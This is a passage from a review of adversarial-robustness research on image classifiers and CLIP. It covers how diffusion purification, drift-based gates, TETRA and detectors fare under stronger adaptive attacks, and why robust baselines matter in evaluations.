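Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. The noise also hides the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so too much of it makes the classifier fail. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the proof doesn't guarantee that the cleaned picture belongs to the same class as the original. In tests of DiffPure reported in an appendix to *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, raising the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89% and increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%.

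This design explains why researchers usually pair a purifier with a standard classifier. The diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples or the classifier, so people can put it in front of a network they already have. If purification works, the classifier receives a nearly clean image. Standard classifiers are more accurate than robust ones on such images, and the perturbations that robust classifiers are built to resist should already be gone.

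The pairing also makes the results easier to interpret. If a robust model with a purifier scores 54%, researchers can't tell from that score alone how much the purifier contributed. A standard network scores 0% under attack without a purifier, so any score it gets with one is the purifier's gain. When a classifier scores above 0% on its own, researchers can still learn about purifiers by keeping the classifier fixed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* and found that attacks built on one purifier often defeat others.

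### What the add-on costs its users

Purification shifts the extra computation from training to every prediction. Nguyen and colleagues timed several purifiers on ImageNet pictures using one H100, a processor made for AI work. Their own purifier took 1.08 seconds per picture, DiffPure took 4.13, and a method by Lee and Kim took 46.98. A service handling a million pictures a day, one at a time, would need about 48 H100s to run DiffPure and 13 to run the fastest of the three. A robust model classifies as quickly as a standard network with the same architecture.

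Users also need a diffusion model trained on images like their own. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 7.65% when the diffusion model was trained on food photographs and 35.48% when it was trained on CIFAR-10. The hospital with the X-rays may therefore avoid retraining its classifier but still have to train a diffusion model.

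Purification also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On Du and colleagues' 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, the standard WideResNet-28-10 scored 95.10% without a purifier and 89.00% after one run of DiffPure. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 runs raised this to 93.33%, but took 50 times the computation. On 100 ImageNet pictures, they report 90% accuracy without purification and 77% for a ResNet-50 with 50 runs. Chen and Lu (2025) argue in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that ordinary clean test sets understate the loss. Classifiers usually learn from pictures with altered colours and angles, but diffusion models do not, so a purifier may change an unusual but harmless picture into one the classifier gets wrong.

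Purification therefore makes most sense for people who expect frequent attacks, have a suitable diffusion model and can't obtain a robust classifier. Someone who expects very few attacks would do better to leave the standard network undefended, by the same calculation that made it a better choice than a robust model.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

In tests by Nie and colleagues, standard networks with an add-on called DiffPure appeared to resist attack better than the robust models of the time. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, a standard WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The best WideResNet-28-10 in their comparison that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50 and 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2, against 37.89% and 39.25% for the best adversarially trained versions.

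These figures depended on how well the attack could follow gradients through the purifier. Computing such a gradient by storing every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and solver errors can send the attack in a poor direction.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened version of the denoising process, small enough to compute gradients through directly. They also used PGD and averaged its gradients over 20 random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under this attack, compared with 74.38% when the same kind of attack used the adjoint method. AutoAttack, the standard attack, left it at 63.60% even with the improved gradients, so it was much too weak here.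 Another diffusion purifier fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

*ADBM* called even these tests insufficient and put DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.83%. Du and colleagues then computed exact gradients through the whole purifier by saving the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed. Their attack lowered this accuracy to 42.75%.

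| Evaluation | Gradient used by the attack | DiffPure on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Revised adaptive attack | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 42.75% |

The large drop from 2022 to 2023 is beyond doubt, but the later drops are not. Du and colleagues tested 510 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about four points, and the last three estimates all lie within that margin. On ImageNet, they found 22% with the ResNet-50 and 34% with the WideResNet-50-2. Those figures come from 100 pictures and could be off by eight or nine points, but even an error that large would not make the original claims hold.

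An evaluation can also make an attack look too strong. A purifier gives a slightly different result on each run, so counting a picture as lost as soon as one run fails exaggerates the attacker's success. Du and colleagues rechecked an earlier attack on DiffPure, called DiffAttack. The published robust accuracy was 46.88%, but it was 61.57% when they averaged over 50 runs for each picture.

The evidence that diffusion purifiers protect against unfamiliar attacks has also weakened. Nie and colleagues reported 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% for DiffPure against the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks in the table above, but they relied on the adjoint method there too. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, score 0.0% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes to the picture. These changes can exceed the usual norm limits, so the result isn't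 directly comparable with the others, but it shows that training a defence without using any particular attack doesn't guarantee protection against all of them.

It is also not settled how much of the remaining 42.75% is protection in the ordinary sense. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes the common explanation, that noise washes out the perturbation. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, so the purifier does not restore the original.

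They attribute DiffPure's robustness to two other effects. First, when they fixed the purifier's random numbers, a group of slightly different inputs shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker's small change therefore has even less effect on what the classifier receives, which is real protection. Second, when the random numbers vary, they move the result much more than the attacker can, which makes it hard to find a useful direction for the attack. Liu and Wei cite an earlier estimate that DiffPure keeps only 16.8% once evaluators control this randomness.

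The relevant figure depends on what the attacker can know. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a replaceable key secret, and new random numbers for each picture resemble such a key. An attacker who understands the purifier but can't predict those numbers is closer to the conditions behind the 42.75% figure. The 16.8% figure is more useful for judging how much protection would remain if the randomness stopped helping.

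### The same purifier on standard and robust classifiers

Lee and Kim also put a diffusion purifier in front of two robust classifiers. One was trained with TRADES, and the other appears to be Gowal70, from Ghamizi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. They attacked every version with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using EOT for the purified ones. The standard network's results with the purifier come from a separate experiment in the same paper, and its 0.0% without the purifier comes from RobustBench. The entries are robust accuracy in per cent.

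| Classifier | No purifier | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 0.0 | 44.77 | 50.43 |
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 | 51.52 |
| Gowal70 | 69.03 | 58.24 | 52.97 |

With 200 noise steps, the purifier gained 50.4 points on the standard network and lost 16.1 on Gowal70. Going from 100 to 200 steps raised robust accuracy on the standard network but lowered it on the two robust models, so someone who tuned the noise on the standard network would have chosen the wrong setting for the robust ones.

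The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and the two experiments may not have used exactly the same purifier settings. The 1.3-point loss on TRADES with 100 steps is also too small to mean much, since results varied by about a point between runs. But such differences are unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points on one classifier and a loss of 16 on another.

With 200 steps, all three systems finished within three points of each other. The purifier seems to have largely determined the result, whichever classifier followed. One possible reason is that purification changes pictures far more than the attacker does. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.316 after purification, about ten times the 8/255 that these robust models were trained to withstand. A robust classifier may have little advantage on pictures changed this much, although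 neither pair of researchers tested this explanation.

Nie and colleagues reported the opposite result. They placed DiffPure in front of the Rebuffi model and found that the combination resisted AutoAttack better than Rebuffi alone. But they had to use the adjoint method to attack the combination, whereas they could use ordinary gradients to attack Rebuffi alone. The adjoint attack is weak, so it inflated the measured robustness of the combination but not that of Rebuffi alone. Lee and Kim's result is therefore more credible, even though the two papers used different robust models.

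### Which claims a standard network can support

Researchers don't need a robust model to test the claim that DiffPure raises a standard WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 43%. The claim is useful to people who have such a network and can't replace it. It is also easier to check than a gain on a robust model, because the undefended accuracy is already 0% and a stronger attack can change only the defended figure.

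The deployment argument can't support the broader claims that purification makes classifiers robust or that it would strengthen any classifier placed behind it. In Lee and Kim's experiment, the purifier greatly improved robustness on a standard network but reduced it on Gowal70 at both noise settings.

Leaving out an undefended robust model is also hard to justify for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where published figures make the comparison easy. Nie and colleagues included one, and the later evaluations reversed their conclusion. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a single run of DiffPure gives 89.00% clean accuracy and 45.69% robust accuracy. The robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench scores higher on both, at 92.16% and 67.73%, without a purifier. Averaging 50 runs of DiffPure gives slightly higher clean accuracy than the robust model, but robust accuracy is still 25 points lower.

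The choice is less obvious on ImageNet. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure with a standard ResNet-50 was much more accurate on clean pictures than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 (71.48% against 63.86%) and about equally robust (38.71% against 39.11%). Their own improved purifier reached 70.74% clean and 42.15% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues' stronger attack has since cut DiffPure's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 to about 22%, though they didn't test Lee and Kim's improved version. Someone who cares more about clean pictures could still prefer a purifier to a robust ResNet-50, but they would need figures for both to decide.

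The comparison with robust models also matters for newer, improved purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study average 46.69% at the same budget, so the record can hold only in a narrower comparison, for example among classifiers of similar size. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was too weak for DiffPure, which is another reason for caution, although the new purifier's shorter denoising process lets an attacker compute full gradients.

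If no robust model exists for a task, as with the hospital's X-rays, someone has to train one to make the comparison. A researcher who wants to help users who can't afford that training may reasonably omit the comparison, provided the researcher limits the claim to standard networks. People deciding whether to buy extra processors for purification would still benefit from knowing what adversarial training could achieve for the same money.

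## Whether a defence's signal exists in a robust model

Many defences depend on a signal, which is either a measurable difference between attacked and clean pictures or some property of the classifier they protect. For example, a detector that flags pictures whose features change a lot when noise is added works only if attacked pictures change more than clean ones. Adversarial training alters how a network responds to small changes, so it can remove a signal that was strong in the standard network or create one that wasn't there. Without its signal, a defence can't work as designed on a robust model, however much headroom that model has.

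### Latent drift in CLIP

The clearest example concerns CLIP, a vision-language model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called features. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the closest. Users can therefore choose their own classes without training the model on them. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested standard CLIP on eight datasets, including pets, cars and satellite images. Its average accuracy was 76.1% on clean pictures and 0.01% under a 100-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

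They then measured latent drift, the distance that a picture's features move when someone adds random noise to the picture:

τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + noise)‖₂

F is CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into features. Attacked pictures drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise.

Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to PGD, which pushes a picture's features into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves the features inside that region, so they hardly move, an effect known as false stability. Strong noise pushes them out of it, and they move a long way back towards the features of clean pictures. A clean picture's features lie in a much broader region, where extra noise moves them gradually.

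Other measurements fit this account. As the noise grew, the features of attacked pictures became steadily more similar to those of clean pictures with the same noise, and CLIP labelled more of the attacked pictures correctly. In a version of CLIP trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every picture raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%, though clean accuracy fell to about 65.5%. The reversal appeared with both uniform and Gaussian noise, and in two standard models, this one and the original CLIP.

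### Using drift to decide when to intervene

An earlier defence for CLIP, test-time counterattack (TTC), changes the incoming picture by up to 4/255 to move its features as far as possible from their starting point. This can push an attacked picture out of its small region, but it also damages clean pictures. TTC therefore has a gate that allows the counterattack only when a picture's features drift unusually little under weak noise. Clean and attacked pictures differ so little under weak noise that the gate also selected more than a quarter of the clean ones.

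Malik and colleagues replaced this gate with one that adds strong uniform noise, up to 24/255, measures the drift, and runs the counterattack only if the drift exceeds 0.85. The new gate left 90.34% of clean pictures unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight datasets.

| How TTC is applied | Clean | Under attack | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| To every picture | 21.3 | 70.9 | 46.1 |
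| With the weak-noise gate | 61.7 | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| With the strong-noise gate | 73.2 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

The new gate raised the average from 65.7% to 71.4% entirely by improving accuracy on clean pictures. Accuracy under attack fell by 0.1 points, so the gate did not make TTC more robust.

Malik and colleagues also used the gate with AOM, a defence that moves a picture's features towards the average features of several noisy copies. In their results table, AOM's best average rises from 65.1% to 72.8% with the gate. Their abstract gives an improvement from 68.4% to 73.2% for this kind of defence, but those figures match a different defence, which tunes CLIP's text prompts. The improvement is large in either case.

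### What an attacker who knew about the gate could do

Malik and colleagues computed every attack on undefended CLIP before applying the defences. They tried four attack methods, and the average for gated TTC stayed between 70.2% and 71.4%, but none of the four accounted for the gate. The 69.6% accuracy under attack therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They justify this assumption by arguing that real attackers rely on public models, and that the gate uses noise only for detection while the defences work on the original picture.

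An attacker who did know about the gate could try to avoid triggering it. One way is to search for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, τ(x + δ) − 0.85)

The first term rewards a wrong label, the second penalises drift above the threshold, and λ sets the balance between them. If the search succeeds, the gate passes the picture unchanged to undefended CLIP, which gets almost every attacked picture wrong. Until someone runs the search, nobody can tell how often it would succeed, so the defence's robustness gain on standard CLIP is unknown.

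### The same measurement on robust CLIP models

Malik and colleagues repeated the drift measurements on two robust versions of CLIP. FARE is a CLIP model with an image encoder fine-tuned by adversarial training on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. DeltaCLIP-L was adversarially trained on the much larger DataComp-1B. For both models, the appendix plots drift on each of the eight datasets under uniform and Gaussian noise. Other plots vary the attack's budget and its objective, which was either to raise the classification loss or to move the image's features as far as possible.

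The curves for clean and attacked pictures nearly coincide on both models, and the reversal under strong noise is largely absent. The explanation predicts this, because adversarial training encourages a network to give a picture similar features before and after an attack, which should remove the small isolated regions.

The two robust models were trained quite differently, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a result on one model. But the evidence consists of average curves, without detection or false-alarm rates. The averages also appear to mix successful and failed attacks. Failed attacks could bring the curves closer together, although a gate needs to catch only the successful ones. Mixing them is unlikely to explain the result on FARE, whose accuracy under attack is 25.86%, but it could matter more on DeltaCLIP-L, whose accuracy under attack is 49.86%.

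Successful attacks on FARE are evidently still common, but they no longer show up in the drift. If clean and attacked pictures drift by similar amounts, a threshold that flags 30% of attacked pictures will also flag about 30% of clean ones. The gate would then do little better than choosing pictures at random. Malik and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to these models.

The defence that the gate controls might still help robust models. Earlier work found modest improvements from applying such defences directly to robust CLIP models. In later tests, however, adding noise to every picture brought no clear improvement on FARE or DeltaCLIP-L, although it raised standard CLIP's accuracy under attack by about 60 points.

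### A defence that needs a robust model

TETRA, a test-time defence for image classifiers, depends on perceptually aligned gradients, which standard networks lack. A gradient indicates how to change each pixel to make a classifier more confident in a given class, and it is perceptually aligned when it points towards features that people recognise. If someone repeatedly adjusts a picture to make an adversarially trained network more confident that the picture shows a dog, it starts to look like a dog. The same process with a standard network usually produces a grainy version of the original.

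Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same property in classifiers made robust by a different method, randomised smoothing. This suggests that it may come with robustness in general. A standard network's gradients needn't be meaningful. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration that one can alter them arbitrarily without changing the network's accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the changes that come from following a standard network's gradients as imperceptible and meaningless.

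The link also seems to work in the other direction, as training for aligned gradients made classifiers more robust, according to *DiffAug* (2023). *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) describes training a classifier so that its gradient for each class points from the current picture towards a representative of that class. The representative can be another picture or the average of many, so the method needs no robust model to copy.

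Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, use these gradients to correct attacked pictures. For every class y, TETRA looks for a change δ that makes the classifier answer y while keeping the change small:

minimise L(x + δ, y) + (γ/2) · ‖δ‖²

Here γ controls how strongly the search penalises large changes. After 30 steps for each class, TETRA chooses the class that needed the smallest change. Suppose an attack has made the classifier label a cat as a horse. The picture still looks like a cat, so turning it into a convincing cat should take a smaller change than turning it into a convincing horse. But on a standard network a tiny, meaningless change can produce almost any label, so the size of the change probably depends little on what the picture shows.

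The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent before and after adding TETRA. Blau and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 for the last column.

| Base model | Trained against | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | Nothing | 95.26 → 93.04 | 0.00 → 1.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.83 → 87.40 | 29.04 → 51.66 |
| Robust WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.33 → 85.00 | 60.77 → 66.86 |
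| Robust WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 91.09 → 88.18 | 65.88 → 72.02 |

The two WideResNet-28-10 models make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. With TETRA, the standard model gained 1.1 points out of 95.3 points of headroom and the robust model gained 6.1 out of 26.6, so someone who had screened TETRA only on the standard model would have discarded it.

Blau and colleagues also tested another test-time defence, DRQ, on the standard network. It raised accuracy under attack from zero to 11.31%, about ten times TETRA's gain, but cut clean accuracy from 95.26% to 10.95%. Accuracy that low is close to guessing, so the gain is another case of the floor effect. On the robust WideResNet-28-10, DRQ raised accuracy under attack by 5.5 points and hardly changed clean accuracy.

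TETRA's gains on robust models have the same weakness as Malik and colleagues' results on CLIP, because Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then applied TETRA to the attacked pictures. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave a picture close to its true class, and a method that compares distances can then easily recover that class.

They did design one attack for a faster version of TETRA, which considers only the classifier's highest-ranked classes. The attack pushed the true class out of this shortlist, which lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on ImageNet with a shortlist of 20. It didn't target the comparison of distances, and an attack that did might reduce or reverse the gains. Still, the results show that TETRA needs something the robust models have and the standard one lacks, since the standard network gained almost nothing even against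 an attacker who ignored the defence.

TETRA also needs about 26 times as much computing time per picture as the robust WideResNet-28-10 alone, and 127 times as much as the WideResNet-70-16.

### What detectors measure

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten early detectors. Some train a second network to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Others use statistical tests or check how the classifier responds to blurring or randomness.

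Many later detectors use the classifier's hidden layers. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes one that uses kernel density to estimate how crowded the space around a picture's features is. Attacked pictures usually land in emptier areas. Another detector measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the features lie from those typical of a class, allowing for the normal spread. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is calculated from a picture's distances to its neighbours, and *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) reports that it differs between original and attacked pictures.

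*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that a detector that depends on a classifier's internal activations applies only to that classifier. Replacing a standard network with a robust one therefore means refitting the detector, and attacked pictures may no longer fall in emptier areas of the activation space. A detector that examines only the picture might work without refitting, but the attacks may also change, since a perturbation that follows perceptually aligned gradients could look less like random noise and more like part of another object.

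Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors on ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and defeated all ten. One design retrains the classifier with an extra class for attacked pictures. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. In a related comparison on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean pictures, even when the attack wasn't adapted to the detector.

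A signal can thus disappear on a standard network too, if the attacker deliberately hides it. Sometimes it disappears even when the attacker ignores the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the LID detector missed attacks of this kind that made the classifier highly confident in the wrong label.

### Detectors on robust classifiers

At least one rejection method has been tested directly on robust classifiers. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined several kinds of adversarial training with a rejection method that uses the classifier's confidence in its answer and a corrected version of that confidence. They report that the method improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under several attacks, including adaptive ones. A confidence signal can therefore remain useful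 after adversarial training, so robust models probably don't remove every difference a detector could use.

Other studies involve robustness but don't test whether a detector that works on a standard model also works on a robust one. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) adversarially train the detector and leave the classifier unchanged to avoid losing clean accuracy. They write that earlier studies, including Carlini and Wagner's, fooled detectors even when the classifiers being protected were adversarially trained. But Carlini and Wagner mainly used ordinary networks, and their retraining with an extra class for adversarial examples differs from adversarial training, which keeps the correct labels.

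*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) compares the outputs of a plain and a robust classifier, which should agree on clean pictures and disagree on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the detector separated clean pictures from PGD attacks almost perfectly. However, the robust classifier relies on shuffling pixels with a secret key rather than on adversarial training, and the paper reports no attack adapted to the detector. The signal requires the plain classifier to fail, so replacing that classifier with a second robust model would probably weaken the disagreement.

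### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to judge detection claims without running a new attack. Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean picture up to distance ε if it labels that picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same picture up to ε/2.

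The classifier runs the detector system on the incoming picture x̂ and returns the label if there is one. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns that picture's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved x by at most 4 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within 8 of x. If it rejects x̂, the search has to succeed, since x itself lies within 4 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different picture x′ first, but x′ is at most 4 from x̂, which is at most 4 from x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is therefore at most 8 from x:

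d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust up to 8, so any label it gives x′ is correct. The argument holds for each picture on which the system is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's at ε.

Nobody could use this classifier in practice. When ε/2 is 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, so there are up to 9^3072 pictures to search, or about 10^2931. Cleverer searches are also difficult, because finding a picture the detector accepts is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a deep network.

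The result is still useful for judging claims because it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the amount of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than computation does, and that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust with unlimited computation at prediction time. If that is right, a detector claim at ε should surprise people as much as a classifier claim at ε/2. This is a judgement about current techniques, which the theorem doesn't prove.

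### One published claim worked through

Tramèr applies the test to a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues from 2021. Against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4, they reported that it missed at most 19% of attacks and falsely rejected at most 20% of clean pictures. The underlying classifier got 5% of clean pictures wrong. Even if these failures never overlapped, the system would still be robust on at least

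100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56%

of pictures. By Tramèr's construction, this implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The best robust classifier he knew of scored 10% at that budget. Either the detector had made an enormous advance in robust classification that its designers never mentioned, or a better attack would defeat it. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, so an attack of this kind can also be too weak.

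Tramèr surveyed 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than the best available. He attributes this mainly to a lack of adaptive attacks. Robust classifiers have improved since then, so anyone applying the test now should compare with current figures.

The argument applies whichever classifier the detector protects. If a detector on a standard network worked as well as claimed, the search would turn that network into a robust classifier without adversarial training. Strong results on standard networks are therefore suspect even without testing whether they carry over to robust models.

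The same comparison can be made for the drift gate, without halving the budget because TTC always gives a label. Standard CLIP with the gate and TTC scored 69.6% under attack, about 20 points more than DeltaCLIP-L without a defence. This gap is more likely to come from differences between the attacks than from a five-step counterattack outperforming large-scale adversarial training. The attack on DeltaCLIP-L targeted the whole system, while the attack on standard CLIP ignored its defence.

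Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any picture if the classifier gives a different label to another picture within ε/2 of it. This detector is also too slow to run, and its clean accuracy drops to the original classifier's robust accuracy. But it provides a standard for detectors added to robust models. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies a detector with about 79% at 8/255. One of the 14 published detectors had a claimed accuracy of only 66% at 8/255.

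### What follows when the signal is missing

The results on FARE and DeltaCLIP-L are good reasons not to add the drift gate to those models, but they don't change any measurement on standard CLIP. Someone who has to keep a standard CLIP model, and whose attackers don't know about the defence, would lose 2.9 points of clean accuracy and get 69.6% accuracy under attack. Those attackers might learn about the defence, which is a serious concern, but tests on robust models can't show whether they would.

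The signal's absence in the robust model shows that adversarial examples do not always drift far under strong noise. Large drift seems to be specific to attacks on standard CLIP models, so a paper that proposes a drift-based defence should limit its claim to those models.

Researchers can check for such a signal before running a full evaluation. Measuring drift requires one extra pass through the image encoder per picture, so comparing clean and attacked pictures on a robust model takes little compute. If the drift distributions for clean pictures and successful attacks overlap almost completely, the gate is unlikely to work on that model. If they differ, researchers still need to measure how much robustness the defence adds, because the attacker may be able to hide the difference or the intervention may do harm.

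## Whether defences add anything to an already robust model

A defence whose signal survives adversarial training may still add nothing to a robust model. Croce and colleagues tested for this in their 2022 study of nine test-time defences. Five of the nine had claimed gains on robust models, but none of those gains survived their tests.

### Nine defences under stronger attacks

All nine defences do extra computation on each image, often by solving a small optimisation problem. Croce and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, except for close-loop control, where it was 2/255. The entries are robust accuracy in per cent, and the gain is in percentage points.

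| Defence | What it changes | Base model alone | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | The features, which should settle at a stable point | 53.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 | −1.7 |
| Hedge Defense | The picture, to raise the loss for every class | 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 | −2.0 |
| Anti-adversary | The picture, to raise confidence in the predicted class | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| AID-purifier | The picture, to satisfy a detector | 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 | −5.5 |
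| Contrastive purification | The picture, to make altered copies of it agree | 59.4 | 63.8 | 58.4 | −1.0 |
| ATLD+ | The picture, in one step against a detector | 7.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | +4.9 |
| Close-loop control | Internal signals, layer by layer | 0.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | +5.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | The picture, to give two altered copies the same output | 0.0 | 51.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Score-based purification | The picture, by adding and removing noise | 0.0 | 69.7 | 33.7 | +33.7 |

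The 34.5% for close-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction. Its designers had reported 50%.

None of the five defences on robust base models improved robust accuracy, and four lowered it. A loss of one or two points is only 10 or 20 pictures out of 1,000, so SODEF, Hedge Defense and contrastive purification may have done no real harm. The re-evaluation may also have been slightly unfair to contrastive purification, which processes pictures in batches, because Croce and colleagues cut the batch from 512 pictures to 50 to fit the experiment on one processor. But none of the claimed gains remained, and better attacks could only lower the defended scores further.

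The defences also slow down every prediction. SODEF doubled the time per picture, Hedge Defense took 46 times as long as its base model, and self-supervised purification took 518 times as long.

### How three of them failed

The anti-adversary defence takes the classifier's label for the incoming picture, changes the picture in two steps to make the classifier more confident in that label, and classifies the result. If an attack has made the classifier label a cat as a horse, the defence increases its confidence in that wrong label. The label almost never changes, so the defended model should have the same robust accuracy as its base model.

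The defence's original evaluation nevertheless gave 79.2%, because the extra confidence flattens the loss around each image and leaves many attacks without a direction to follow. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the final label, and got 66.6% both with and without the defence. Perturbations they computed on the base model with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, lowered both scores to 63.7%, so the 66.6% in the table overstates the base model's robustness too.

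Hedge Defense changes the picture by up to 8/255 to raise the loss for all ten classes at once. It is based on the idea that wrongly classified pictures have steeper gradients, so the change should weaken a wrong answer much more than a right one. The defence takes 20 PGD steps from a random starting point. An attacker may find the gradient through those steps useless, and must also deal with slightly different results on each run.

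If the gradient is useless, attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a value by 1 usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real filter to get the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if the filter had returned the picture unchanged. This works because rounding moves each value only slightly.

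For the randomness, attackers use EOT, the averaging of gradients over n random runs:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(D(x + δ, rᵢ), y)

Here D is the classifier with its defence, and rᵢ is the set of random numbers in run i. A direction that raises the average loss is likely to work on the next run as well, even though the attacker can't predict that run's random numbers.

Hedge Defense's designers had tried an attack equivalent to BPDA, but it did not account for the random starting point. Croce and colleagues combined BPDA with four EOT runs, computed the perturbations against a five-step version of the defence, and tested them on the full 20-step version. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on three robust base models.

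| Base model alone | With Hedge Defense, attack computed on the base model | With Hedge Defense, worst case including the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |

Against an attacker who ignored it, the defence would appear to help all three models, by 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, the changes were −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points. The false gain was largest on the least robust model, perhaps because that model gets the most attacked pictures wrong, which gives a defence more to correct.

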